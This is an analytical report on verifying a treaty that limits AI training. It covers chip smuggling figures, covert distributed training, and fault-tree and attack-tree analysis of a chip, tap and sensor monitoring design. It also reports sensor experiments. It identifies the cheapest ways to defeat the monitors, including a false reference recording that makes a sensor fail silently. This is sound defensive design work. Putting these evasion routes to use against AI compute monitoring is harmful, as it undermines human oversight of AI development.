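Smugglers already divert AI chips on a large scale, in breach of American export controls. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its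 user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so this is an estimate by analogy, like the simplest of Listner and colleagues' proposals for secret nuclear sites.

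Smuggling matters to an AI treaty because a Verifier would probably check the Declaration against sales records, and those records can be very wrong about where smuggled chips are. For example, Epoch AI relays press reports that a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Smuggled chips would not automatically violate the treaty, since the state that received them could declare them.

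Existing chips may be easier to trace if both governments cooperate. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends, but does not predict, a deal in which the United States and China locate nearly all their chips and move them to data centres that each country can audit. The project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the countries would find the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

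The remaining 1.5 per cent is still about 330,000 H100-equivalents, if Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. The smuggling figures are also a reason for caution about the estimate, because chips with wrong sales records are the hardest to trace.

Renting computing is a shortcut in a path analysis, because the Prover does not have to smuggle, transport, house or power any chips. Export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing abroad, and Epoch AI does not count this computing. Detecting covert training on rented chips means finding out what a customer is doing in a declared data centre, possibly in a country outside the treaty, rather than searching for hidden chips.

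Location checks could make diversion harder. The CSET researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A ping-based check times a signal between the chip and trusted servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

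The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, partly because ping-based checks have serious limitations. One concern for a treaty is how a chip proves its identity when it replies. If it uses a key that depends on the same vendor root key as attestation, then theft of that root key (event R in the example design) would weaken both the search for diverted chips and the checks inside the declared data centre.

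### Housing the chips and running the training

A leading AI cluster is hard to conceal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems with more than 100,000 chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city. But its dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, built from public sources, covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of those that exist, which suggests that public information alone would miss most of the smaller clusters. Many of the missing ones are probably unadvertised rather than deliberately hidden, and a Verifier would also have satellites and informants.

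A Prover could also spread the work over many small sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but in newer methods each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges compressed updates with the others. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled whether this could defeat a strict treaty, using MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) as the test case. The draft would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

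Rahman found that a developer using only unregistered sites and ordinary internet connections could exceed every existing or proposed training limit within about two years. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, $31 million to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and $3.8 billion to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations raises the hardware cost more than a hundredfold because large numbers of small sites work together inefficiently.

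The low-end figures are better supported than the high-end ones. The largest published training run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the draft treaty's limit but only a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Rahman also finds that the resulting models would be worse than expected for the amount of computing used, because the limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a smaller model than it otherwise would. A run with as much effective computing as GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, would produce a model only as good as one from a well-designed central run with less than a third of that computing.

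Such a run would still need fewer than 50,000 H100 chips. If the AI Futures Project's estimate applied to the stock at the end of 2025, the untraced chips would be enough for about seven such runs.

Rahman expects little from limiting internet speed or monitoring traffic, because the updates are small and encrypted. Chip tracking, whistleblowers and limits on memory look more promising. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the draft now also requires registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory. This nearly doubles the cost of evasion and means evaders need five times as many sites. People have to set up and maintain each extra site, so more people have the chance to report it.

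### Comparing three routes

Suppose a Prover can train a forbidden model at a hidden site, in its declared data centre or across many small sites. The probabilities below are invented, and we assume for now that the checks are independent.

| Route | Chance of detection at each step | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Obtaining chips 0.3; housing and power 0.5; training 0.1 | 0.685 |
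| Declared data centre | Secret training 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distributed training | Obtaining chips 0.2; running the sites 0.4 | 0.52 |

For the hidden site, the Verifier misses all three steps with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315, which leaves a 0.685 chance of detection. For distributed training, it misses both steps with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Even if designers improve the monitoring of the declared data centre until it detects 90 per cent of secret training, the chance of detection on the weakest route stays at 0.52. All three layers of the example design guard the declared data centre, so designers could remove every single point of failure from the design without making the regime as a whole more likely to catch a Prover who looks for the safest route.

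Better chip tracing would help more, because two routes depend on obtaining chips in secret. If it added 0.2 to the chance of detection at that step, the overall chance of detection would rise to 0.775 for the hidden site and 0.64 for distributed training. The declared data centre would then have the lowest chance, at 0.6, and detection there would be worth improving. The IAEA's rule is to favour objectives that cover many paths because a single measure can then improve detection on several routes.

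The same step is also a shared dependency. If the Prover falsifies the sales records behind the chip tracing, the chance of detection falls from 0.685 to 0.55 for the hidden site and from 0.52 to 0.4 for distributed training. If the Verifier also uses those records to decide which buildings to examine by satellite, false records would defeat that search too. Only the 0.1 chance of noticing the training itself would remain for the hidden site, which would change from the best-guarded route to the worst-guarded.

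However, a Prover may not choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Secret work in a declared data centre needs no new chips or buildings, so Listner and colleagues' formula would give it a higher value. Suppose success there is worth 1, compared with 0.6 at a hidden site and 0.5 for distributed training, and exposure carries a penalty of 0.5. If there are no false alarms, the payoff for staying honest is zero.

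| Route | Chance of detection | Expected payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | 0.685 | −0.15 |
| Declared data centre, before the improvement | 0.6 | +0.10 |
| Declared data centre, after the improvement | 0.9 | −0.35 |
| Distributed training | 0.52 | −0.02 |

Before the improvement, the Prover's best choice is to cheat in the declared data centre, even though distributed training is less likely to be caught. After it, no route is worth taking, so the improvement is enough to deter this Prover despite leaving the weakest route unchanged. But the margin is thin. If distributed training became slightly cheaper and its value rose from 0.5 to 0.55, cheating would be worthwhile again.

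### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Separated plutonium has few peaceful uses, so finding it in an undeclared place is strong evidence of a violation. Because AI chips have many legitimate uses, a warehouse of unregistered chips might break a reporting rule but would not show that anyone had trained a forbidden model. The Verifier may detect one step on a path to covert training without recognising the path, since, as Rahman points out, an inspector who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run.

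The AI map goes out of date faster than the nuclear one because training algorithms keep improving. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, so the IAEA can define a significant quantity and use it for decades. Rahman uses an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run that needs 45,000 chips today would need 15,000 in a year and 5,000 the year after. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow the improvement to 50 per cent a year. Even then, the run would need only 20,000 chips after two years. An estimate of how many untraced chips are harmless therefore needs regular revision.

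A slowdown would also make longer covert training runs worthwhile. At present, a training run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a run started later with better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget would overtake it. Rahman puts the limit at about two years under the treaty's slower progress. The Prover could then use fewer chips, but whistleblowers and inspectors would have more time to find them.

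AI development also has no agreed physical model. The nuclear version lists the processes that exist and the signs each one leaves. An AI version would have to cover the initial training that Rahman modelled, the later stages that refine a model, and ways to avoid most of this work, such as stealing a finished model. Developers keep many of their methods secret and change them often, so experts might not agree on what to include.

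The calculations leave out any route that is missing from the map. MIRI's draft treaty already prohibited secret training across networked sites, but MIRI had set the connection speed that triggers registration at 25 gigabits per second because it thought home internet connections were too slow to train large models. Rahman's simulation showed that the route was workable, and MIRI added the memory limit afterwards.

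## Building an attack tree or fault tree and reading off what defeats the design

Acquisition path analysis gives each step on a route a single probability of detection. To see what that probability depends on, an analyst can draw a fault tree or an attack tree and list its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with only one member.

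### From missile launches to computer security

According to Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed fault trees for the US Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the Minuteman nuclear missile's launch control system. Boeing then applied the method to the whole weapon. Its *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, has two top events, an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch. Under the plan, seven contractors drew trees for their own equipment, and an integrating contractor combined the results. The trees for a treaty design would also need to be combined, because separate trees for each monitoring device cannot show that two devices share a part.

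Boeing began using fault trees on commercial aircraft around 1966, and the nuclear industry adopted them in the 1970s. NASA was slower. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The leading reference is still the *Fault Tree Handbook* that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, based on a course for its staff and contractors. Fault trees now have an international standard, IEC 61025. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists finding single points of failure among their uses.

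Attack trees apply the same structure to deliberate attacks. Weiss described "threat logic trees" in 1991, and *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularized the idea with the example of a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly. Eavesdropping on the owner is one way to learn the combination, but it works only if the burglar also gets the owner to say the combination aloud. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gave attack trees a formal semantics, which defines precisely which attacks a tree represents. An analyst can use it to prove that two trees of different shapes describe the same attacks.

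### Gates, and the shape of a verification tree

Gates connect the events in a tree. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues suggest checking the drawing by asking whether the events below each OR gate are more specific descriptions of the event above it, and whether the events below each AND gate together cause the event above it.

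When an analyst negates the four subgoals of Baker and colleagues, they become the inputs to an OR gate, each a specific kind of undetected violation. Baker and colleagues divide two of them further. A false declaration can concern training, inference (running a finished model) or work unrelated to AI, and a hidden cluster can stand alone or sit inside a known data centre. This gives seven branches. Each has an AND gate below it, because the Prover has to get past every layer that guards that branch.

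Vesely and colleagues advise designers to put AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible, since this helps eliminate single points of failure. The tree for an AI agreement cannot have an AND gate at the very top, because the Prover can choose its route. Designers can at best put an AND gate directly below each route. Even then, the tree omits the case where the Prover combines a little secret work on several routes. That case would need its own branch.

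Some events appear in several branches. Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme can serve every subgoal, so its failure belongs under the AND gate of every branch. The programme is not a single point of failure as long as each branch has another layer that still works.

Two other gates are useful for verification. A threshold gate requires at least k of its n inputs, so it can represent a voting rule, such as one that requires alarms from two layers out of three. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for fault trees, includes it among the standard types. A sequential gate, unlike a plain AND gate, requires its inputs to occur in a particular order. Vesely and colleagues found that engineers seldom need one, but order often matters in an attack. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022) makes a sequential AND one of its three basic operators.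 In the example design, a false reference recording (event D) helps the Prover only if the Verifier calibrates the sensors with it before the secret training starts.

### Working down one step at a time

Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to find the immediate causes of each event before going further down the tree. Their training exercise shows why. A pump fills a tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then stop the pump, and a timer should stop it if the switch fails. Both safeguards act through the same relay, so if its contacts stick closed, the pump keeps running until the tank bursts.

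The students' most common mistake was to jump from the burst tank straight to the pressure switch, which made them miss the relay. With the failure rates in the exercise, the relay accounts for 86 per cent of the risk. A second relay would help, but Vesely and colleagues prefer a relief valve on the tank, which responds directly to the pressure.

An analyst could make a similar mistake with the example design. Going straight from "the taps raise no alarm" to "the Prover defeated the taps" would overlook the trusted cluster that analyses the taps' data and the team that inspects the taps.

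### From 48 combinations to seven

The top event in the example design, undetected training in the declared data centre, happens only if all three layers fail. The tree therefore has an AND gate at the top and an OR gate below it for each layer. With + for OR and × for AND,

Top event = (R + F + L) × (T + C + I + L) × (D + C + I + L).

The brackets contain the events that defeat attestation, the taps and the sensors, in that order. R is a stolen root key, F subverted firmware, L a flaw in the shared library, T an attack on the taps, C a compromised trusted cluster, I a compromised inspection team and D a false reference recording.

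Analysts can find the minimal cut sets with MOCUS, a computer program from 1972 that works from the top of the tree downwards. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes it as a table that starts with a single cell. When the program reaches an AND gate, it replaces the gate with its inputs in the same row. When it reaches an OR gate, it adds rows so that each input has its own. For the example, this takes five steps:

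1. The table has one row, which contains the top event.
2. The AND gate turns this into one row with three entries: attestation fails, taps fail, sensors fail.
3. Attestation can fail in three ways, which makes three rows.
4. The taps can fail in four ways, which makes 12 rows.
5. The sensors can fail in four ways, which makes 48 rows.

Many of these rows are redundant. An event that occurs twice in a row counts only once, so the row L, L, L becomes simply L. The program also deletes any row that contains all the events of a shorter row, because the extra events are unnecessary. Thirty of the 48 rows contain L, and only {L} survives from those. The other 18 shrink to six in the same way; for instance, {R, C} makes {R, T, C} redundant. Seven minimal cut sets remain:

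- {L}
- {R, C}, {R, I}, {F, C} and {F, I}
- {R, T, D} and {F, T, D}

L is the only single point of failure. The trusted cluster and the inspection team each support two layers, but a Prover that compromised either one would still have to defeat chip attestation, by stealing the root key or subverting the firmware. Engineers often require that no single failure should disable a system. Vesely and colleagues note that this is equivalent to requiring that no minimal cut set has only one member, so one can check the rule by looking for one-member sets in the list.

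An analyst can also list the minimal path sets, the smallest groups of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. The three in the example are {R, F, L}, {T, C, I, L} and {D, C, I, L}. If none of the events in a set happens, one layer and everything it relies on are intact. L belongs to all three sets, so the Verifier cannot rely on any layer unless the library is sound.

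If the voting rule changes so that the Verifier acts only when at least two layers raise an alarm, a threshold gate replaces the AND gate at the top. The minimal cut sets are then {L}, {C}, {I}, {T, D}, {R, T}, {R, D}, {F, T} and {F, D}. The new rule is meant to prevent false accusations, but it raises the number of single points of failure from one to three with no change to the equipment.

### Giving attestation its own library

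Suppose the designers give chip attestation a separate cryptographic library, and let L2 stand for a flaw in it. The first bracket becomes R + F + L2, and the tree now has 12 minimal cut sets. Nine are pairs that combine one of R, F or L2 with one of C, I or L. The other three combine one of R, F or L2 with both T and D.

The list is longer, but the design is stronger because no single event now defeats it. Analysts therefore look at the size of the minimal cut sets before they look at the number. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) also treats small cut sets as the sign of a vulnerable system. The improvement depends on the two libraries having independent code, because a flaw in code that both had copied would again be a single point of failure.

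Size is only a rough guide, because a pair of likely failures can be more dangerous than one very unlikely failure. The analyst needs probabilities to compare them.

To illustrate, we can assume that the events are independent and that each has a probability of 0.05. Attestation has three ways to fail, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143. The taps and the sensors have four each, so each fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 0.185. The probability that all three fail is the product, 0.0049, or about one in 200.

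That answer is wrong because the layers share events. A correct calculation can start by separating the cases in which L does and does not happen:

- L happens with probability 0.05, and the design then fails whatever else happens.
- L does not happen with probability 0.95. The Prover then needs R or F, which has probability 0.0975, together with C, I or the pair T and D, which has probability 0.0998. The two together have probability 0.0097.

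The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0097, or 0.059, twelve times the first answer.

| Method | Shared library | Separate library for attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the failure rates of the layers | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Count each shared event once | 0.059 | 0.021 |

Separating the library cuts the true risk by almost two-thirds, but simply multiplying the layers' failure rates would show no benefit. Each layer still has the same number of ways to fail, so its failure rate is unchanged. The remaining gap between 0.0049 and 0.021 comes from the events that the taps and sensors still share.

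The exact figures are rough estimates. Vesely and colleagues aim only for the right order of magnitude, and write that greater precision "is not believed". They also warn that when every set in a tree contains two or more events, the true risk may be far higher than the calculated one, because the events in a set may depend on each other. The figure of 0.021 is therefore more useful for comparing the two designs than for predicting how often either would fail.

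### Measuring the importance of each event

Importance measures rank events by how much they contribute to the risk. The simplest method in Vesely and colleagues adds up the probabilities of all the minimal cut sets that contain an event, then divides by the total for all minimal cut sets. In the original tree, {L} has probability 0.05, each pair has 0.0025 and each triple has 0.000125, for a total of 0.06025. This total is slightly higher than the true probability, 0.059, because it counts some overlaps twice. L's importance is 0.05 divided by 0.06025, or 83 per cent.

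| Event | Importance, shared library | Importance, separate library |
|---|---|---|
| L, flaw in the shared library | 83% | 33% |
| L2, flaw in attestation's own library | – | 33% |
| R, stolen root key | 9% | 33% |
| F, subverted firmware | 9% | 33% |
| C, compromised cluster | 8% | 33% |
| I, compromised inspectors | 8% | 33% |
| T, defeated taps | 0.4% | 2% |
| D, false reference recording | 0.4% | 2% |

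The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because a pair counts towards both of its members. With the shared library, L is the obvious thing to fix. Ruling out L would cut the risk from 0.059 to 0.0097, whereas ruling out subverted firmware would cut it only to 0.055. Once attestation has its own library, six events are equally important, so no single repair stands out.

T and D have very low values in both columns because they contribute only when they occur together with a third event. A safety engineer would be right to leave them until last, but a security analyst would not, because a Prover can choose to cause all three events.

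### Finding the cheapest attack

Schneier assigns a cost to each attack step and looks for the cheapest way to reach the goal. In his example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, threatening them becomes the cheapest attack, at $60,000. The bribe now costs $60,000 more, but the cheapest attack costs only $40,000 more because the burglar can switch to a threat.

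Suppose the events in the example design have these costs for the Prover, in arbitrary units: L 9, R 6, F 3, C 4, I 3, T 1 and D 1. The cost of a minimal cut set is the sum of its members' costs.

| Minimal cut set | Cost |
|---|---|
| {F, T, D} | 5 |
| {F, I} | 6 |
| {F, C} | 7 |
| {R, T, D} | 8 |
| {L} | 9 |
| {R, I} | 9 |
| {R, C} | 10 |

The cheapest attack is {F, T, D}, which combines three events and costs 5. The single point of failure costs almost twice as much, and giving attestation its own library would not raise the cost of the cheapest attack. Protecting the firmware would help most, because F appears in the three cheapest sets. Ruling out F would raise the cost of the cheapest attack to 8. Ruling out T or D would raise it only to 6, and ruling out any other single event would leave it at 5.

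Analysts often keep large trees manageable by discarding cut sets above a certain size, but this can miss a deliberate attack. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Discarding the larger sets is usually reasonable for independent accidents, because a triple failure is so rare. In the example, however, keeping only single events and pairs would discard {F, T, D}, the attack that costs the Prover least.

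A Prover that has to stay hidden cares about how many chances it gives the Verifier to notice, as well as the cost of the attack. Suppose each event it causes carries an independent 10 per cent risk of exposure. An attack through L alone then has a 10 per cent risk, an attack that needs two events has a 19 per cent risk, and one that needs three has a 27 per cent risk. The Prover's best choice is the attack with the lowest total of attack cost and expected cost of exposure, so it depends on how much the Prover fears exposure.

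| Cost of exposure | {F, T, D} | {F, I} | {L} | Best for the Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 10.0 | {F, T, D} |
| 20 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 | {F, I} |
| 40 | 15.8 | 13.6 | 13.0 | {L} |

The single point of failure becomes the best target once exposure costs the Prover more than about 33 units. A severe penalty for cheating should deter most violations, but it also makes the shared library more attractive to a Prover that cheats anyway. Separating the library would still do little to stop this Prover. If exposure costs 40 units, separation would raise the Prover's lowest expected cost only from 13.0 to 13.6, because {F, I} is nearly as good a target.

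The ranking also depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students are unlikely to resort to bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals may accept the risk of prison. A Prover with no access to the inspectors cannot use any set that contains I. A Prover that already knows of a flaw in the library can achieve L with very little effort, so the single point of failure is also its easiest target.

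### Why repeated events break the simple calculation

Calculating costs from the bottom of the tree upwards, without listing cut sets, can give the wrong total when the cheapest attack uses a shared event. Under Schneier's rules, an OR gate costs as much as its cheapest input and an AND gate costs the sum of its inputs. In the example, the cheapest way to defeat attestation is F at 3, and the cheapest ways to defeat the taps and sensors are T and D at 1 each. The total of 5 is correct only because the cheapest attack uses no shared event.

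Suppose better equipment raises the cost of T and D to 4 each. Compromising the inspection team, at 3, is now the cheapest way to defeat either the taps or the sensors. Working upwards, the analyst adds 3 for the firmware, 3 for the taps and 3 for the sensors, and gets 9. But the Prover has to compromise the inspection team only once, so {F, I} costs 6. The shortcut counts that attack twice and overstates the cost of defeating the design by 50 per cent. The same double counting gave the false probability of 0.0049.

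Whether a repeated event should count more than once depends on what it stands for. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018) mentions several semantics for attack trees, including a propositional one and a multiset one. In the propositional semantics, an event either happens or does not, however often it appears in the tree. A multiset can contain the same step more than once, so the attacker may have to carry it out each time. The propositional version is right for a flaw in a library, which the Prover can exploit wherever the library is in use. The multiset version is right if the Prover has to bribe the inspectors again for every device. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) addresses this kind of ambiguity by showing how to specify a question properly before calculating the answer.

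Repeated events also limit the reuse of trees, one of the main attractions of attack trees. Schneier points out that analysts can use a tree for one product inside a larger tree, and that they need only the value at its root. This lets specialists in locks and cryptography work separately. But the root value doesn't show which components produced it. If separate teams analysed attestation, the taps and the sensors and each passed on one number, nobody could tell from those numbers that all three analyses included the same library.

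According to Ericson's slides, the shortcut is safe for a module, which is a branch that shares no events with the rest of the tree. An analyst can replace a module with a single number. In the example, the branch containing R and F is a module because neither event appears anywhere else. The taps and the sensors are not modules because both contain C, I and L. For these, the analyst has to list the minimal cut sets or split the calculation into cases for each shared event, as in the calculation for L.

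### Adding the defender's choices

An ordinary attack tree treats the defences as fixed. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Kordy and colleagues proposed attack–defence trees in 2010 to include both sides. A defender can attach a countermeasure to an attack, and the attacker can attach a way around it. The survey reports that for a wide class of semantics, adding defences does not increase the computational complexity of analysing the tree.

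*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) assigns each gate to the attacker or the defender, and each side chooses which of its own steps to take. The paper uses a Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative beats in one respect without being worse in another. For a treaty, the front could show how much protection the Verifier gets for each level of spending.

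In the example, suppose an independent check of the reference recording costs 2 units and rules out D, better firmware protection costs 5 and rules out F, and a separate attestation library costs 3.

| Defences | Cost to the designers | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Check of the reference recording | 2 | 6 |
| Separate library | 3 | 5 |
| Firmware protection | 5 | 8 |
| Recording check and firmware protection | 7 | 9 |

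Every option except the separate library is on the Pareto front. The library costs more than the recording check and gives less protection against the cheapest attack, but it removes the only single point of failure and cuts the risk of random failure by almost two-thirds. A designer who considered only the cheapest attack would therefore reject the repair that ranks first for reducing random failure. It is sensible to fund both the library and the firmware if possible, since a treaty has to withstand accidents as well as attacks.

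### Accidents happen at random, but attackers choose

One ground rule in Boeing's plan for Minuteman is that failures occur "in a random manner". This assumption suits relays and valves, because engineers can test many of them and count how often they fail. Whether a relay wears out also doesn't depend on whether the backup timer has broken. Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is correct when the failures are independent.

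A Prover that wants to cheat causes failures together and on purpose. With each event at 0.05, the set {F, T, D} has a probability of 0.000125, one of the lowest among the ways the design can fail. But if the Prover attempts it and each step succeeds eight times in ten, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is about four thousand times higher. The 0.05 combined the chance that the Prover tries with the chance that it succeeds, and only the chance of success is a property of the equipment.

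The chance that the Prover tries a particular attack also depends on the defences. If the Verifier brings in a better inspection team, the Prover is less likely to approach the inspectors and more likely to attack the cluster. A fault tree with fixed probabilities would include the first change but miss the second, so it would overstate the benefit of the new team. This problem does not arise with the pressure tank, because better relays would not make the timer more likely to fail.

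Probabilities are still useful for accidental failures in the tree, such as a library flaw that nobody planted or a sensor that an engineer calibrated with the wrong recording. For deliberate attacks, an analyst can consider the chance that an attempt succeeds, its cost, the skill it requires and the risk of exposure, and compare these across several kinds of Prover.

These inputs need research and regular revision. Schneier expects the values to change as attacks become easier and analysts learn more. He uses the encryption program PGP to show how wrong intuition can be. Users worried about key length, but an attacker could read their messages far more easily by recording what they typed. An analyst could make the same mistake with the example design by concentrating on the cryptography, when the cheapest attack in the tree does not involve breaking it.

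The list of minimal cut sets depends on the structure of the tree, not on any of these numbers. Provided that the tree has no missing branches, L would be a single point of failure whether it cost the Prover 9 units or 900. An analyst can therefore complete the list before anyone has agreed on costs or probabilities, which helps when a treaty's equipment does not yet exist.

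## Examining each monitoring device with failure modes and effects analysis

A fault tree contains only the failures that an analyst thinks of while working down from the top event. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the components, so it can find failures that nobody had connected with the top event. The analyst lists each way a component could fail in its own row of a worksheet, and records the local effect on the component, the end effect on the whole system, and how an operator would notice the failure.

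The US military issued its first FMEA procedure in 1949, according to Flaig's *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2015). The best-known version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), also called MIL-STD-1629A. The department withdrew MIL-STD-1629A in 1998, but its worksheet remained in use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance, for instance, bases the columns in its ballast system example on those in the American worksheet. The current international standard is IEC 60812, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018).

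The older American standard excludes software, while IEC 60812 covers any combination of hardware, software and processes that include human action. This matters for AI verification because an analyst who followed the American standard's scope would list a current sensor's coil, cable and power supply, but not the recording of normal work that the software compares the sensor's readings with.

### Worksheet rows for a tap and a sensor

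The Department of Defense gives analysts a checklist of ways in which almost anything can fail. A device may operate too early, fail to operate when needed, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce degraded output. Applied to the network taps and current sensors in the example design, the checklist produces rows like these:

| Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the design | How the Verifier would notice |
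|---|---|---|---|
| Tap loses power | No fingerprints arrive | Taps cannot detect secret work until somebody repairs them | The data stops |
| Silent corruption: tap drops some fingerprints | The record looks complete but has gaps | Secret traffic can escape the taps | Only by sending known test traffic through the cable |
| Tap's clock is wrong | Fingerprints carry the wrong times | Honest traffic seems not to match the Declaration, which could lead to a false accusation | Many mismatches at once, or comparison with another clock |
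| Seal on the sensor's enclosure breaks | Nobody can rule out tampering | Readings since the last inspection lose their value as evidence | Inspectors find it on their next visit |
| False calibration: the reference recording is wrong (event D) | Software compares readings with the wrong pattern | Secret training can pass for declared work | Only by running known training as a test |

The clock and the false calibration belong to different top events, so an analyst who considered only missed violations might leave out the clock. The seal's row also depends on equipment that does not fully exist yet. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

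### Loud and silent failures

The last column matters most for a monitoring device. A loud failure gives some sign that something is wrong, as when a tap loses power and its data stops. A silent failure gives no sign. Because a monitor normally raises no alarm, a broken one can look exactly like a working one observing an honest Prover.

Silent failures also last longer. If a tap loses power once in ten years on average and the Verifier repairs it within two days, it is out of action about 0.05 per cent of the time. If a silent fault is just as rare but only a yearly test reveals it, the fault lasts six months on average and the tap is out of action 5 per cent of the time. A Prover that needs to stay hidden would prefer to cause the silent fault even if it lasted no longer.

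Analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. If a failure is undetectable, the Department of Defense requires them to also ask what a second failure would do, because the first may still be there when the second happens.

### An experiment with a current sensor

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a verification sensor fails. Kimpson tested a sensor much like the one in the example design, using a coil that picks up changes in current. He clamped the coil around the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared activities were a small language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and the chip idling, while training was prohibited.

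Kimpson then disguised training in five ways. Two mixed it with declared work, by alternating between training and declared work (time-sharing) or running both as parallel processes (co-location). The other three changed the training itself, for instance by varying the timing of its steps or lowering the chip's power limit.

Kimpson fitted the detection software only to recordings of declared work, with no examples of training. The software scores each five-second window of current by how much it differs from that work. It flags windows that score above a threshold and starts an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in a second group of recordings of declared work.

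An earlier study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), also measured an H200's supply current, but its software learned from labelled examples of training and other work. It recognised training with 97 per cent accuracy in model families it had not seen. According to Kimpson, however, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one disguise missing from the examples, until a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent. Software that compares the current only with declared work should be less vulnerable to unanticipated disguises.

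With good reference recordings, Kimpson's method worked very well:

- It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, for every disguise.
- It detected all 188 episodes of time-shared training in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest lasted about five seconds.
- It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The figure for false alarms is the weakest of the three. The chip was active for only about 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The software raised no alarm while the chip generated text, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, a large site with 1,000 sensors would get about 2,700 a day. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not involve AI. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was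 in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

The detection results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A state would try harder to evade the detector than Kimpson, who did not adjust the disguises to beat it and left out the one that had done the most damage in earlier studies.

### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's reference has two parts, the recordings used to fit the software and the recordings used to set the threshold. Both come from the Prover's own chip, and the Prover controls what that chip runs. Kimpson tested what happens when either part is incomplete or includes recordings of training. The table shows how often the software flagged windows from co-located training in these cases.

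| Reference recording | Co-located training flagged | Behaviour on declared work | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | One alarm | None |
| Text generation only | 100% | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Fitted to text generation only; idle recordings help set the threshold | 0% | No alarms | Silent |
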